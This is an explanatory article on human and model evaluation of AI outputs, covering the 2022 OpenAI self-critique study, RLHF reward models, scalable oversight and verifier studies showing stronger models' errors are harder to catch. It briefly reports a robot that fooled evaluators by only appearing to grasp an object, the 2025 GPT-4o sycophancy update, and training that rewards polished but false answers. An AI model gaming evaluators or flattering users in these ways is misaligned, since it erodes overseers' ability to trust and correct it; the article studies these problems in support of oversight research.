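# Why human labelers find less to criticize in the answers of more capable AI models

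## How people judge model outputs, and the 2022 study of critiques

Large language models are programs that generate text, and the companies that build them rely on people called labelers to judge its quality. Most labelers are contractors who rank, rate or criticize what a model writes, and developers use their judgments both to train models and to test them. These judgments are useful only to the extent that labelers can see what is wrong with an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI reported that labelers more often found nothing to criticize in a summary when a more capable model had written it. More capable models may make fewer mistakes. Their mistakes may also be subtler, labelers may lack the time or knowledge to find them, and some kinds of training reward answers for looking right.

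### From ratings to behavior

After its initial training on web text, a language model only continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush, then continues with loosely related facts and stray web text. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of the methods that produce this change.

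The standard method for training models with human feedback comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers after a screening test. The labelers first wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, continuing its training on this smaller, chosen set of examples. Next, the labelers ranked four to nine model answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

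The reward model learns from pairs. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, and in each pair the labeler has preferred one answer to the other. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. The scores summarize what labelers preferred, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Labelers do not always prefer the same answer. Those who produced the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another in 72.6% of comparisons.

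In the last step the reward model stands in for the labelers, so their oversights affect training along with their good judgment. For example, a labeler who doesn't check dates may prefer a polished answer with a false date to a plain, correct one. If this happens often enough, the reward model learns to score polish above accuracy, and the language model shifts toward polished answers, including ones with false dates. Lambert calls the reward a proxy objective for this reason, and writes that when a model is optimized too hard for it, the reward typically keeps rising while the quality of the answers peaks and then falls. To limit the damage, Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward when the model drifted too far from its state before reinforcement learning.

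In an early case, described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to the desired behavior. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

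In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it markedly more flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI initially thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Tests before release mostly looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, although some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off.

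Labelers also make random mistakes, but these matter less. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment that swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of training pairs. Wrong labels in about 16% of pairs halved the average margin by which one reward model scored preferred answers above rejected ones. For a larger model, halving the margin took about 33%. Random mistakes don't consistently favor one kind of answer, so they tend to cancel out given enough data. But when most labelers miss an error in the same way, the reward model learns it as if it were a preference.

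RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on demonstrations and a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains models on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Human judgment still matters most where a program can't check the result, as with summaries, essays and advice.

### Scalable oversight

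People cannot reliably judge much of this work without help. It is hard to spot every bug in a large program or every factual error in a long essay, as OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate feedback on such work scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. The older one, from 2016, is about how to train models well with a limited amount of human oversight. The newer one, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), is about how to supervise systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills involved. More hours of checking would ease the first problem but might do little for the second. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the critique study, argues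 in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate does not rise as AI improves, so he expects RLHF to start failing at some point. Careful selection of judges and better review tools can help, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers them unlikely to be enough. Researchers have proposed several methods that use AI to assist the human judge, but according to *Comprehension Audits*, there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using one in production as of October 2026.

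### The design of the 2022 study

Saunders and colleagues tested a simple way to help people judge an answer, which is to have a model write critiques of it. Each critique points out a specific flaw in ordinary language. The method depends on critiques being easier to judge than answers. For instance, a programmer can often confirm a reported bug in a minute after failing to find it in an hour.

The answers being judged came from what the researchers called the base task. For their main results, this was topic-based summarization, which means summarizing one aspect of a text instead of the whole. The texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and other web articles, mostly news. Labelers read a passage, wrote one to eight questions about it and answered them, usually in two to ten sentences. The researchers asked for topics that a keyword search would not settle. They also asked for at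 least one question per passage that the text did not address, for which the correct summary was an empty one. The dataset contained over 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 passages.

This task is not hard, since people understand it well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. OpenAI named this as an important limitation of the work. Using a simple task made the experiment practical, because labelers could in principle check everything by reading the passage, but it also made the study a proof of concept for overseeing difficult work, not a direct test of it.

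OpenAI hired the labelers as contractors and paid them by the hour. All were fluent in English and most were native speakers. The researchers sent instructions and answered questions over Slack, and they generally gave 5% of tasks to ten labelers at once to see how closely their rankings agreed. Summaries have no answer key, so the labelers' judgments were both the training data and the measure of the models' performance.

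Each model learned several tasks besides summarizing. The table gives the number of training examples for topic-based summarization. The training mix also included some ordinary summarization and question-answering data from earlier in the project.

| Task | What the model receives | What it produces | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base task | Passage and question | An answer | 6,235 |
| Critiqueability | The same, plus an answer | Yes or no: does the answer contain a flaw? | 31,279 |
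| Critique | The same, plus an answer | A description of one flaw | 15,277 |
| Helpfulness | The same, plus an answer and a critique | Yes or no: does the critique point out a real shortcoming? | 41,724 |
| Refinement | The same, plus an answer and, in half the cases, a critique | An improved answer | 14,323 |

An example from the paper shows how the tasks fit together. The passage is a short story whose narrator describes an unusual king who is quiet, gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself. It closes with thanks to "king Steve", and then to "Minecraft Steve", the default character in the video game Minecraft. The question is a request to summarize the story's setting. The answer places the story in a medieval kingdom, describes the king as good and active, and adds that the narrator is a child who has always wondered why he is so different. It reads well enough that someone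 who had only skimmed the story might accept it. The critiqueability label is yes, because the answer has a flaw. The critique is that the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, and its helpfulness label is also yes. The refinement places the medieval kingdom in Minecraft and keeps the rest of the answer almost word for word.

The researchers had to collect these examples in rounds because most of the tasks required model output. They first trained a model on human-written summaries. Labelers then criticized and ranked that model's answers and wrote refinements. Once a model could write critiques, it produced eight to 16 per answer, and labelers marked which ones were helpful. Under the instructions, a critique had to be specific and deal with one issue, so saying that an answer "could be better" did not qualify. Labelers also graded each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical.

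### One model as writer and critic

The researchers trained a single model on all the tasks together, including writing summaries and criticizing them, so that writer and critic would have the same abilities. With separate models, a critic might have found no flaw only because it had less knowledge than the writer. The researchers expected a jointly trained model to recognize the same mistakes in either role. A self-critique is a model's critique of an answer from a model of its own kind and size.

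For the yes-or-no tasks, the researchers took the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" and divided the first by the sum of the two. This gave a critiqueability score for each answer and a helpfulness score for each critique. On the critique task, the model had to name a flaw even if the answer was perfect, but the researchers could use the two scores to judge whether the critique was worth having.

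To see how these abilities change with capability, the researchers fine-tuned five pre-trained models of the same general type as GPT-3. The five were not all directly comparable, partly because their initial training had used different data, so ordering them by size could have been misleading. The researchers instead ordered them by their loss on the fine-tuning data, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the text that labelers wrote. Among the comparable models, those with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had lower loss. In the paper, a "larger" model means one with lower loss on these tasks.

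All of this training was supervised, so the models learned to imitate what labelers had written, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Saunders and colleagues list this as a limitation, because reinforcement learning had improved models like InstructGPT a good deal and because a critic trained by imitation is unlikely to raise a point that no labeler would have raised. But the lack of reinforcement learning also rules out one explanation for the flaws labelers missed in these models' summaries, since the models had never been rewarded for winning labelers' approval.

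### Four tasks with known answers

Labelers can be wrong about summaries, so the researchers added four synthetic tasks in which a program could check whether an answer was correct and whether a critique was valid.

- In addition, the model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critique names a wrong digit and gives its correct value.
- In 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science, the model must choose true or false for each variable so that every clause of a logical formula holds, and a critique names a clause that fails.
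- In alphabetizing, the model sorts a list of words, and a critique names a missing or extra word or two neighbors in the wrong order.
- In the reading task, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage from a dataset called RACE, and a critique names a wrongly answered question and gives the right answer.

The researchers picked synthetic tasks in which a critique is easier to check than a full answer, and set the difficulty so that most of the models could sometimes succeed. Training began with 100,000 solved problems per task. A second round added 100,000 judgments of whether an answer was correct, half of them on wrong answers, and 50,000 critiques of those wrong answers. Each model trained on mistakes from its own first-round answers, whereas in summarization all five models trained on the same data. A difference between two models on a synthetic task can therefore reflect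 the mistakes they trained on as well as their capability.

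## What it means for an answer to be uncritiqueable

Saunders and colleagues call an answer uncritiqueable if labelers find nothing to criticize in it. In their 2022 study, this was true of under 15% of the summaries from the weakest models and over 30% of those from the best. The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how much chance goes into the choice of each word, and the pattern was equally visible at all temperatures.

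An answer is called "uncritiqueable" when a labeler reads it and writes no critique. The word is stronger than this observation supports, because a different labeler, or the same labeler on a second reading, might write one.

### Where the label came from

The researchers got the "uncritiqueable" label as a by-product of collecting critiques. Labelers saw a passage with several questions and several model answers to each question. They rated every answer from 1 to 7, ranked the answers, and then wrote critiques of each, roughly in order of severity. The researchers recorded an answer as uncritiqueable if the labeler wrote no critique of it. Labelers had to write at least one critique of any answer they rated below 7, so every uncritiqueable answer had the top rating. When labelers later found none of the model-written critiques of an answer helpful, they also judged whether any helpful critique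 existed.

Under this rule, a trivial critique counts as much as a serious one. In one of the paper's examples, a labeler accepted as helpful the critique that "principals" should be "principles" in a summary about human rights policy. A model could therefore raise its share of uncritiqueable answers by avoiding small slips in otherwise sound answers, even if it made just as many serious errors.

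Critiques also had to be specific, so a labeler who felt uneasy about an answer but couldn't name a problem had to give it a 7. Labelers could skip an answer that closely resembled another one. If any skipped answers counted as having no critique, they would have inflated the share of uncritiqueable answers, especially for a model that often repeated itself.

Labelers' ratings did not always match their critiques. In an example from a related experiment, a labeler reviewed a misleading answer that said soldiers had come to take a girl's mother, when they had come to take her father. The labeler marked this as a critical error but still rated the answer 7 out of 7.

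### Correct, flawless, persuasive and legible answers

The table distinguishes "uncritiqueable" from four other properties an answer can have. The word is easily misread as a synonym for "correct" or "convincing".

| Property | An answer has it if |
|---|---|
| Uncritiqueable | a labeler finds no flaw in it |
| Correct | everything it states is true |
| Flawless | it is correct and has no other flaw, such as an important omission or a confusing sentence |
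| Persuasive | it leads a reader to believe that it is right |
| Legible | a reader can easily follow it and tell whether it is right |

A summary's correctness depends only on the summary and the passage it summarizes, but whether it is uncritiqueable, persuasive or legible also depends on who reads it and how much time they have.

An answer can be accurate and still have flaws. One model's summary of Noël Oakeshott's family gave her parents' names and occupations, the year she married and how many children she had. A labeler rejected the critique that the summary was inaccurate, but accepted the critique that it should name the children. This distinction matters for the study because most of its models' critiques were about missing content, and fewer were about false statements.

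An answer can also be uncritiqueable without being correct. Another passage is a story about a man who works at a golf course and finds his coworker dead. A human-written summary placed them at a "court". One labeler gave the summary 7 out of 7 and wrote no critique, while another, who could consult model-written critiques, pointed out the mistake. The summary was legible, and anyone who reread the story could have caught the error in seconds.

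A mathematical proof that skips a crucial step may be correct but not legible. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026), language models criticized one another's answers to mathematics questions. A critic could claim either that an answer was incorrect or that it was obscure, meaning that a checker could not verify it with reasonable effort. Either claim, if upheld, counted against the answer. Labelers in the 2022 study could likewise object that a summary was confusing. But a reader who is lost in a long technical answer may have no specific criticism to write, in which case the answer's obscurity makes it uncritiqueable. Such an answer is not necessarily persuasive, since a reader can fail to find the flaw in an argument and still not believe the conclusion.

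One summary can read better than another and be less faithful to its source. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), people rated human-written summaries and summaries from five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without knowing which was which. Three people rated each set on four five-point scales. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat the human writers on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points, but the human writers beat all five models on faithfulness to the source and on informativeness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points. Labelers who judged mostly by how a summary read would have favored the two models, whereas checking the summaries against the source would have led them to favor the human writers.

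### Tasks on which someone always objects

One careful labeler may object to an answer that another considers perfect. One question in the 2022 study asked what a text said about asynchronous programming. A human-written answer said only that it was one of the methods Python uses to run multiple tasks at once. One labeler rated this 7 out of 7. Another, who could see model-written critiques, considered it a major omission that the answer never explained how the method works. The first labeler may have missed a flaw, or the two may have had different ideas of how much a summary should include.

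Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that on more subjective tasks, where labelers have different preferences, there may be no uncritiqueable answers unless someone first decides how to settle disagreements. For example, one reader may find a poem too plain while another finds it too ornate. Marro and colleagues restrict their method for a similar reason. It works best where short, checkable evidence, such as a counterexample or a failed test, can show that an answer is wrong, and there is no such evidence for a poem.

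For subjective tasks, the share of answers that count as uncritiqueable also depends on how many people review each one. Suppose each labeler independently has a 10% chance of objecting to an answer as a matter of taste. A single labeler will pass the answer 90% of the time, but ten labelers will all pass the same answer only about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

People disagree about the quality of summaries and translations, even though these are less subjective than poetry. Labelers in the 2022 study agreed about 75% of the time when they compared two answers, and no more often when they compared two critiques. Translation researchers have measured disagreement more finely by asking annotators to mark the exact characters where a translation goes wrong. According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), human annotators in a 2025 competition scored 47% on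 a measure of overlap where 100% is a perfect match. The best automatic systems scored between 9% and 13%. The human score exaggerates disagreement over a yes-or-no label, because two people can mark different characters and still agree that a sentence contains an error. But it does suggest that labeling an answer as flawed is partly a judgment about what counts as a flaw.

### Fewer flaws or more missed flaws

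Suppose, for simplicity, that labelers never object to a flawless answer. An answer is then uncritiqueable either because it has no flaws or because it has flaws that the labeler missed. If u is the uncritiqueable share, f the share of answers that are flawless, and m the miss rate, meaning the share of flawed answers in which the labeler finds no flaw, then

u = f + (1 − f)m

The 2022 study measured u but had no independent measure of f or m. Suppose 10% of a weak model's answers are flawless. If 15% are uncritiqueable, the other 5% must have flaws that labelers missed. Since 90% of all the answers are flawed, m is 0.05 / 0.90, or about 5.6%.

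Suppose a stronger model's uncritiqueable share is 30%. If labelers are as good at finding its flaws as before, the flawless share must have risen to about 26%. If the flawless share is unchanged, the miss rate must have risen to about 22%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 answers.

| | Flawless | Flawed, labeler objects | Flawed, labeler finds nothing | Total uncritiqueable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
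| Weak model | 100 | 850 | 50 | 150 |
| Strong model that makes fewer flawed answers | 259 | 700 | 41 | 300 |
| Strong model whose flaws are harder to find | 100 | 700 | 200 | 300 |

The two strong models can't be told apart from the labelers' records alone, because each has 700 answers with a critique and 300 without. But the 300 are much more reliable if they come from the model that makes fewer flawed answers. About 14% of its uncritiqueable answers contain a hidden flaw, compared with 33% for the weak model and about 67% for the strong model whose flaws are harder to find. The same rise in u can therefore mean that an uncritiqueable answer deserves more trust than before, or much less.

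A combination of the two explanations also fits. If 18% of the stronger model's answers are flawless and labelers miss the flaws in about 15% of the rest, they find nothing to criticize in about 30% of all its answers. The stronger model could even produce fewer flawless answers than the weak one, since 5% flawless answers and a miss rate of about 26% give the same total.

In practice labelers sometimes object to things that are not flaws, which the formula ignores. In one part of the study, labelers wrote deliberately misleading summaries and later judged other people's critiques of them. They considered only 73% of the critiques from unassisted labelers valid. All of these summaries had a planted flaw, so the figure doesn't reveal how often labelers fault a flawless answer, but it does show that invalid critiques were common. If a is the share of flawless answers to which a labeler wrongly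 objects, the formula becomes

u = f(1 − a) + (1 − f)m

If 10% of the weak model's answers are flawless and labelers wrongly criticize 20% of those, an uncritiqueable share of 15% implies that labelers find nothing to criticize in about 7.8% of the flawed answers. Eliminating the false alarms would raise the uncritiqueable share only to 17%. Fewer false alarms could double the share only if many more of the weak model's answers were flawless to begin with. Invalid critiques also hide some misses, because an answer still counts as critiqueable when a labeler overlooks a false date but complains about a harmless phrase.

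Labelers in the study found more flaws in the same kind of answers when they had model-written critiques to consult, so they clearly missed some without them. But the model-written summaries in that experiment all came from the best model, so it doesn't show whether the miss rate rose from the weakest model to the strongest. On the four synthetic tasks, a program checked the answers, so there could be no misses or false alarms, and the uncritiqueable share was the share of correct answers.

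Marro and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity when they tried to rank models. They considered scoring each model separately on writing questions, answering them and criticizing answers, but gave up on separating question-writing from criticism. When an answer survives criticism, the question may have been easy or the critic may have missed a real error. The outcome is the same either way, but the two explanations have opposite implications for the scores. They concluded that an answer with no successful critique has only survived the scrutiny of particular critics who made a particular amount of effort.

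They also found a way to expose some missed errors without an answer key. If two models give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, even if critics refuted neither. Among 3,779 pairs of answers that had survived criticism, their automatic check flagged 160, or about 4%, as incompatible. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs of leading models. This is modest evidence that surviving answers from stronger models contain fewer errors, at least in mathematics and with models as critics. However, the check would not catch cases where both models make the same mistake.

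### An easy task without an answer key

Saunders and colleagues used the share of outputs that people considered "perfect" as one measure of quality. The first limitation they list is that they had no answer key for summaries. Because labelers may have trusted the models' summaries too much or made mistakes, Saunders and colleagues warn that all their measures for summaries could be flawed.

As in training, mistakes that labelers share do more harm than random ones, and they concerned the researchers most. If each of three labelers misses the flaws in a random 22% of flawed answers, all three will miss them in only about 1%. But if all three lack the same piece of background knowledge, adding labelers will change little. Either situation could produce the same share of uncritiqueable answers.

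The task was also easy, taking people up to about ten minutes. The miss rate should be lower on such a task than on a long proof or a large program, where a labeler may have no realistic way to check everything. Even a modest increase in passage length seems to have made a difference. In an experiment with longer passages than those used in training, unassisted labelers found flaws in just 54% of the best model's summaries, although the researchers had asked them to think of as many critiques as they could. People more likely checked these summaries less thoroughly, since the model is unlikely to have written better summaries of longer texts. The researchers had told labelers to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have contributed.

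Two years later, another OpenAI paper, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), stated that typical people could already no longer consistently evaluate language models' output without help. It cited the models' strong performance on PhD-level science questions as evidence. That performance is a good reason to expect labelers to miss more on hard subjects, but it doesn't measure how much they miss.

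### No repetition with newer models

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 measurement with models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers still ask people to judge summaries by current models, as Liu and colleagues did, but they mostly collect ratings and rankings. A model can rank first even if every one of its summaries has a flaw, so these results don't measure the share of summaries that are uncritiqueable.

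Machine translation has a closer equivalent. In 2026, WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, included a task in which systems had to predict whether a translated passage was "Error-Free". The organizers defined an error-free passage as one that needs no corrections to be fluent and faithful to the source, and has no problems of style or register. They derived the correct labels from human annotations, much as Saunders and colleagues derived theirs from critiques, but a translation also had to reach a minimum score to count as error-free.

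The conference's results over the years do not provide a trend like the one from 2022, partly because the organizers keep making the test harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organizers used a model to estimate how difficult each source text would be to translate and kept the most difficult ones, because translation systems had become so capable. Professional annotators then marked the errors. If they found as many as in earlier years, the systems could still have improved.

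How often annotators find major errors in a system's translations seems to depend on the choice of texts. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere, reports human annotations of translations by one strong system on two of the conference's test sets. Averaged over nine languages, annotators marked at least one major error in 15.8% of passages from the 2024 set and 24.0% of passages from the 2026 set. Because the system was the same, the difference presumably comes mostly from harder texts, although the annotators were not all the same people and worked in different months. The change varied by language, with the share falling from 29.9% to 19.3% for Korean and rising from 14.2% to 34.9% for Mexican Spanish. Unlike the 2022 study, which compared models on a single task, these figures compare texts for a single system. They also leave out minor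 errors, which would have been enough to make a summary critiqueable in 2022.

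## Why the errors of stronger models are harder to detect

The labelers' records from 2022 could not show whether labelers missed more flaws in the answers of stronger models. On tasks with an answer key, however, researchers can give one checker wrong answers from many models and count how many it catches from each. In these tests, checkers usually catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors. Part of the reason is that the most noticeable errors tend to disappear first as models improve, so the remaining ones are subtler on average, even if nothing in training rewards hiding them.

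### How selection makes errors subtler

Suppose a checker rejects 95% of answers that contain an obvious error and 30% of answers whose only errors are subtle. A weak model writes 1,000 answers, of which 400 have an obvious error and 100 have only subtle ones. The checker rejects 410 of these 500 wrong answers, or 82%. A better model also writes 1,000 answers, of which 20 have an obvious error and 100 have only subtle ones. The checker rejects 49 of these 120 wrong answers, or 41%. It now misses a larger share of the wrong answers, although no error has become subtler and the number of wrong answers it accepts has fallen from 90 to 71.

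The number of wrong answers the checker accepts can also rise, because one answer may contain several errors. The checker rejects an answer for its obvious error, whatever else is wrong with it. If the better model avoids the obvious error but repeats a subtle one, the answer is still wrong and is now more likely to pass. Suppose 100 of the 380 answers that no longer have an obvious error still have a subtle one. The checker would then accept 141 wrong answers instead of 90.

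OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* (2024) gives an early description of the effect, stating that ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler as it becomes more accurate. Selection may also help explain why Saunders and colleagues found larger models' answers harder to critique, since those models were not rewarded in training for winning approval.

Stronger models make fewer obvious errors in computer code. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), language models added annotations to programs so that a proof tool could verify them. Syntax errors, which the tool reports immediately, spoiled 27% of GPT-4's attempts and 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a similar contrast in formal proofs. DeepSeek-V3.1 made about 33 errors per proof, most of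 them in syntax, whereas syntax errors were a minority of the errors stronger models made.

Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, worked out an extreme case in which the checker is perfect at its own job. A model solved grade-school word problems, and an answer succeeded only if it was both correct and in the required format. The checker looked only at the format. Cieślak and Łubiński scored it by the chance that it would rank a random successful answer above a random failed one, counting ties as half. If q is the share of failed answers that have the right format, the checker ties on those and ranks all the others correctly, so its score is

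1 − q/2

Before further training, q was 0.16 and the score was about 0.92. After training, the model almost always used the right format, q was 0.96, and the score was about 0.52, barely better than chance. The checker had not changed, but nearly all the remaining failures were of a kind it had never been able to detect. A labeler who is good at spotting wrong names and dates would face the same problem with a model that no longer makes those mistakes.

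However, improving a model does not always remove the errors that are easiest for checkers to find. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorted two models' failed proofs on 245 university-level problems by type of error.

| Type of error | Intern-S2-Preview-35B (weaker) | GPT-5.5 (stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong strategy or misread problem | 48 | 41 |
| Unsupported assumption or misapplied theorem | 17 | 12 |
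| Faulty reasoning or calculation | 81 | 26 |
| Incomplete or badly connected argument | 18 | 2 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 177 | 94 |

GPT-5.5 chose a wrong strategy almost as often as the weaker model but made about a third as many reasoning errors. This fits the idea that some errors disappear sooner than others as models improve. But when the same two models checked a separate set of proofs, most of the invalid proofs they accepted contained reasoning errors, and only 10% to 14% had a wrong strategy. This may be because reasoning errors were more common in that set. If reasoning errors are harder to catch, GPT-5.5's improvement removed many errors that a checker would have missed.

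### Testing the same checkers on different models

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model's strength affects the checking of its answers, using GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered problems as a generator and judged the answers of all 15 models as a verifier. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions, 1,196 in general knowledge and 901 in verbal reasoning. Each problem had a known answer, which the verifiers did not see. A verifier wrote out its reasoning and then declared the answer correct or incorrect.

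Two rates describe how well a verifier does:

- The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts.
- The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

The miss rate is 1 minus the true negative rate. Neither the true positive rate nor the true negative rate is enough alone to judge a verifier, since one that accepts everything has a perfect true positive rate and a true negative rate of zero.

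Strong models fail mostly on hard problems, so a simple comparison would have mixed the effect of the model with the effect of the problem's difficulty. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each model answer every problem 64 times and measured the true negative rate only on problems that every model had answered wrongly at least once. They used one wrong answer per model for each problem and averaged the results over eight random selections.

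As generators became stronger, verifiers accepted correct answers slightly more often, from an already high rate, but rejected wrong answers much less often. In mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The pattern held in all three subject areas and for nearly all verifiers. It also held for two verifiers that reason at length before judging, for a larger model with 235 billion parameters, and with instructions to solve the problem first or to check the answer step by step.

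In one problem, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick odd primes, which covers 26 of the 36 possible pairs. Llama-3.1-8B identified these cases correctly, then added in the pairs with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 100%. Qwen2.5-72B noticed the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o forgot that both people could pick 2, counted 25 pairs and calculated correctly from there. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this answer and repeated the mistake in its explanation, even though it had solved the problem correctly when checking Llama-3.1-8B's answer.

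GPT-4o's mistake was an omission. According to *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), omissions are the hardest errors for both people and models to detect, because the checker has to notice what is missing. A contradiction or an invented fact is easier to find because it appears in the text.

To see whether the example was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, check nearly 99,000 wrong answers for surface-level errors, meaning self-contradictions, basic mistakes of arithmetic or fact, and missing final answers. The wrong answers from stronger models contained fewer of these errors. This supports the selection explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini may have missed some errors in the more polished answers.

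Mistakes in the answer keys could also exaggerate the effect. If a key is wrong, a strong model that solves the problem is marked wrong, and a verifier that rightly accepts its answer appears to have missed an error. Zhou and colleagues rechecked apparent mismatches between answers and keys, but rechecking would mainly catch correct answers written differently from the key. Faulty keys are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it appeared across many datasets and the kinds of errors also changed.

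### Hard problems cause a different mistake

Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, then divided the problems by difficulty into four equal groups. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected showed no clear trend.

This seems to happen because verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own solutions are more likely to be wrong on hard problems, which leads them to reject correct answers. In one case, GPT-4o rejected the correct probability of 1/3 because it had calculated 1/5. When verifiers wrongly rejected answers to hard problems, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in their own solution.

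Harder problems can therefore lower the uncritiqueable share by leading to more false objections, while stronger generators can raise it by leading to more missed errors. This difference is less clear for verifiers that reason at length, because they also caught more errors on easier problems. It may not hold for labelers, who may let an answer pass when they can't follow it.

### Whether accepted answers become less reliable

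A higher miss rate doesn't necessarily make accepted answers less reliable, because a stronger generator also makes fewer errors. If p is the share of the generator's answers that are correct, TPR the true positive rate and TNR the true negative rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − p)(1 − TNR) / [p × TPR + (1 − p)(1 − TNR)]

As an illustration, suppose a weaker generator is right 50% of the time, and a checker has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a true negative rate of 0.80 on its answers. A stronger generator is right 80% of the time, and the checker's rates on its answers are 0.92 and 0.40. Each generator writes 1,000 answers.

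| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 500 | 800 |
| Correct answers accepted | 450 | 736 |
| Wrong answers | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 | 120 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 18% | 14% |

The stronger generator's accepted answers are slightly more reliable, even though 60% of its errors pass the check, compared with 20% of the weaker generator's. But checking improves the stronger generator's answers much less. It reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to 14% for the stronger generator, and from 50% to 18% for the weaker one. If the true negative rate for the stronger generator fell below about 0.18, its accepted answers would be less reliable than the weaker one's. Zhou and colleagues measured a rate of 0.17 in one pairing, though with generators whose accuracy differed from this example.

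The example also shows that testing a checker on one generator's errors can give a misleading estimate of how well it will catch another's. Someone who measured the true negative rate on the weaker generator's answers and assumed that it still applied would expect about 5% of the stronger generator's accepted answers to be wrong, but the actual figure would be almost three times as high. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends testing a checker on errors from the generator it will be used with, since a checker can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss that generator's typical ones.

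Zhou and colleagues observed this shrinking benefit in real models. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points, because filtering helped the weaker model more. For the strongest generators, using GPT-4o as the verifier improved accuracy little more than using the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

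### Tests with stronger generators

The generators in this study are well behind the leading models of 2026. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used more capable ones. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems, and experts labeled all 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. The same three models served as verifiers. All three caught errors most easily in the solutions of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest generator, which got only four of 72 fully correct. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's, although GPT-5 produced more fully correct solutions. So capability seems to matter, but it does not fully determine how detectable a model's errors are.

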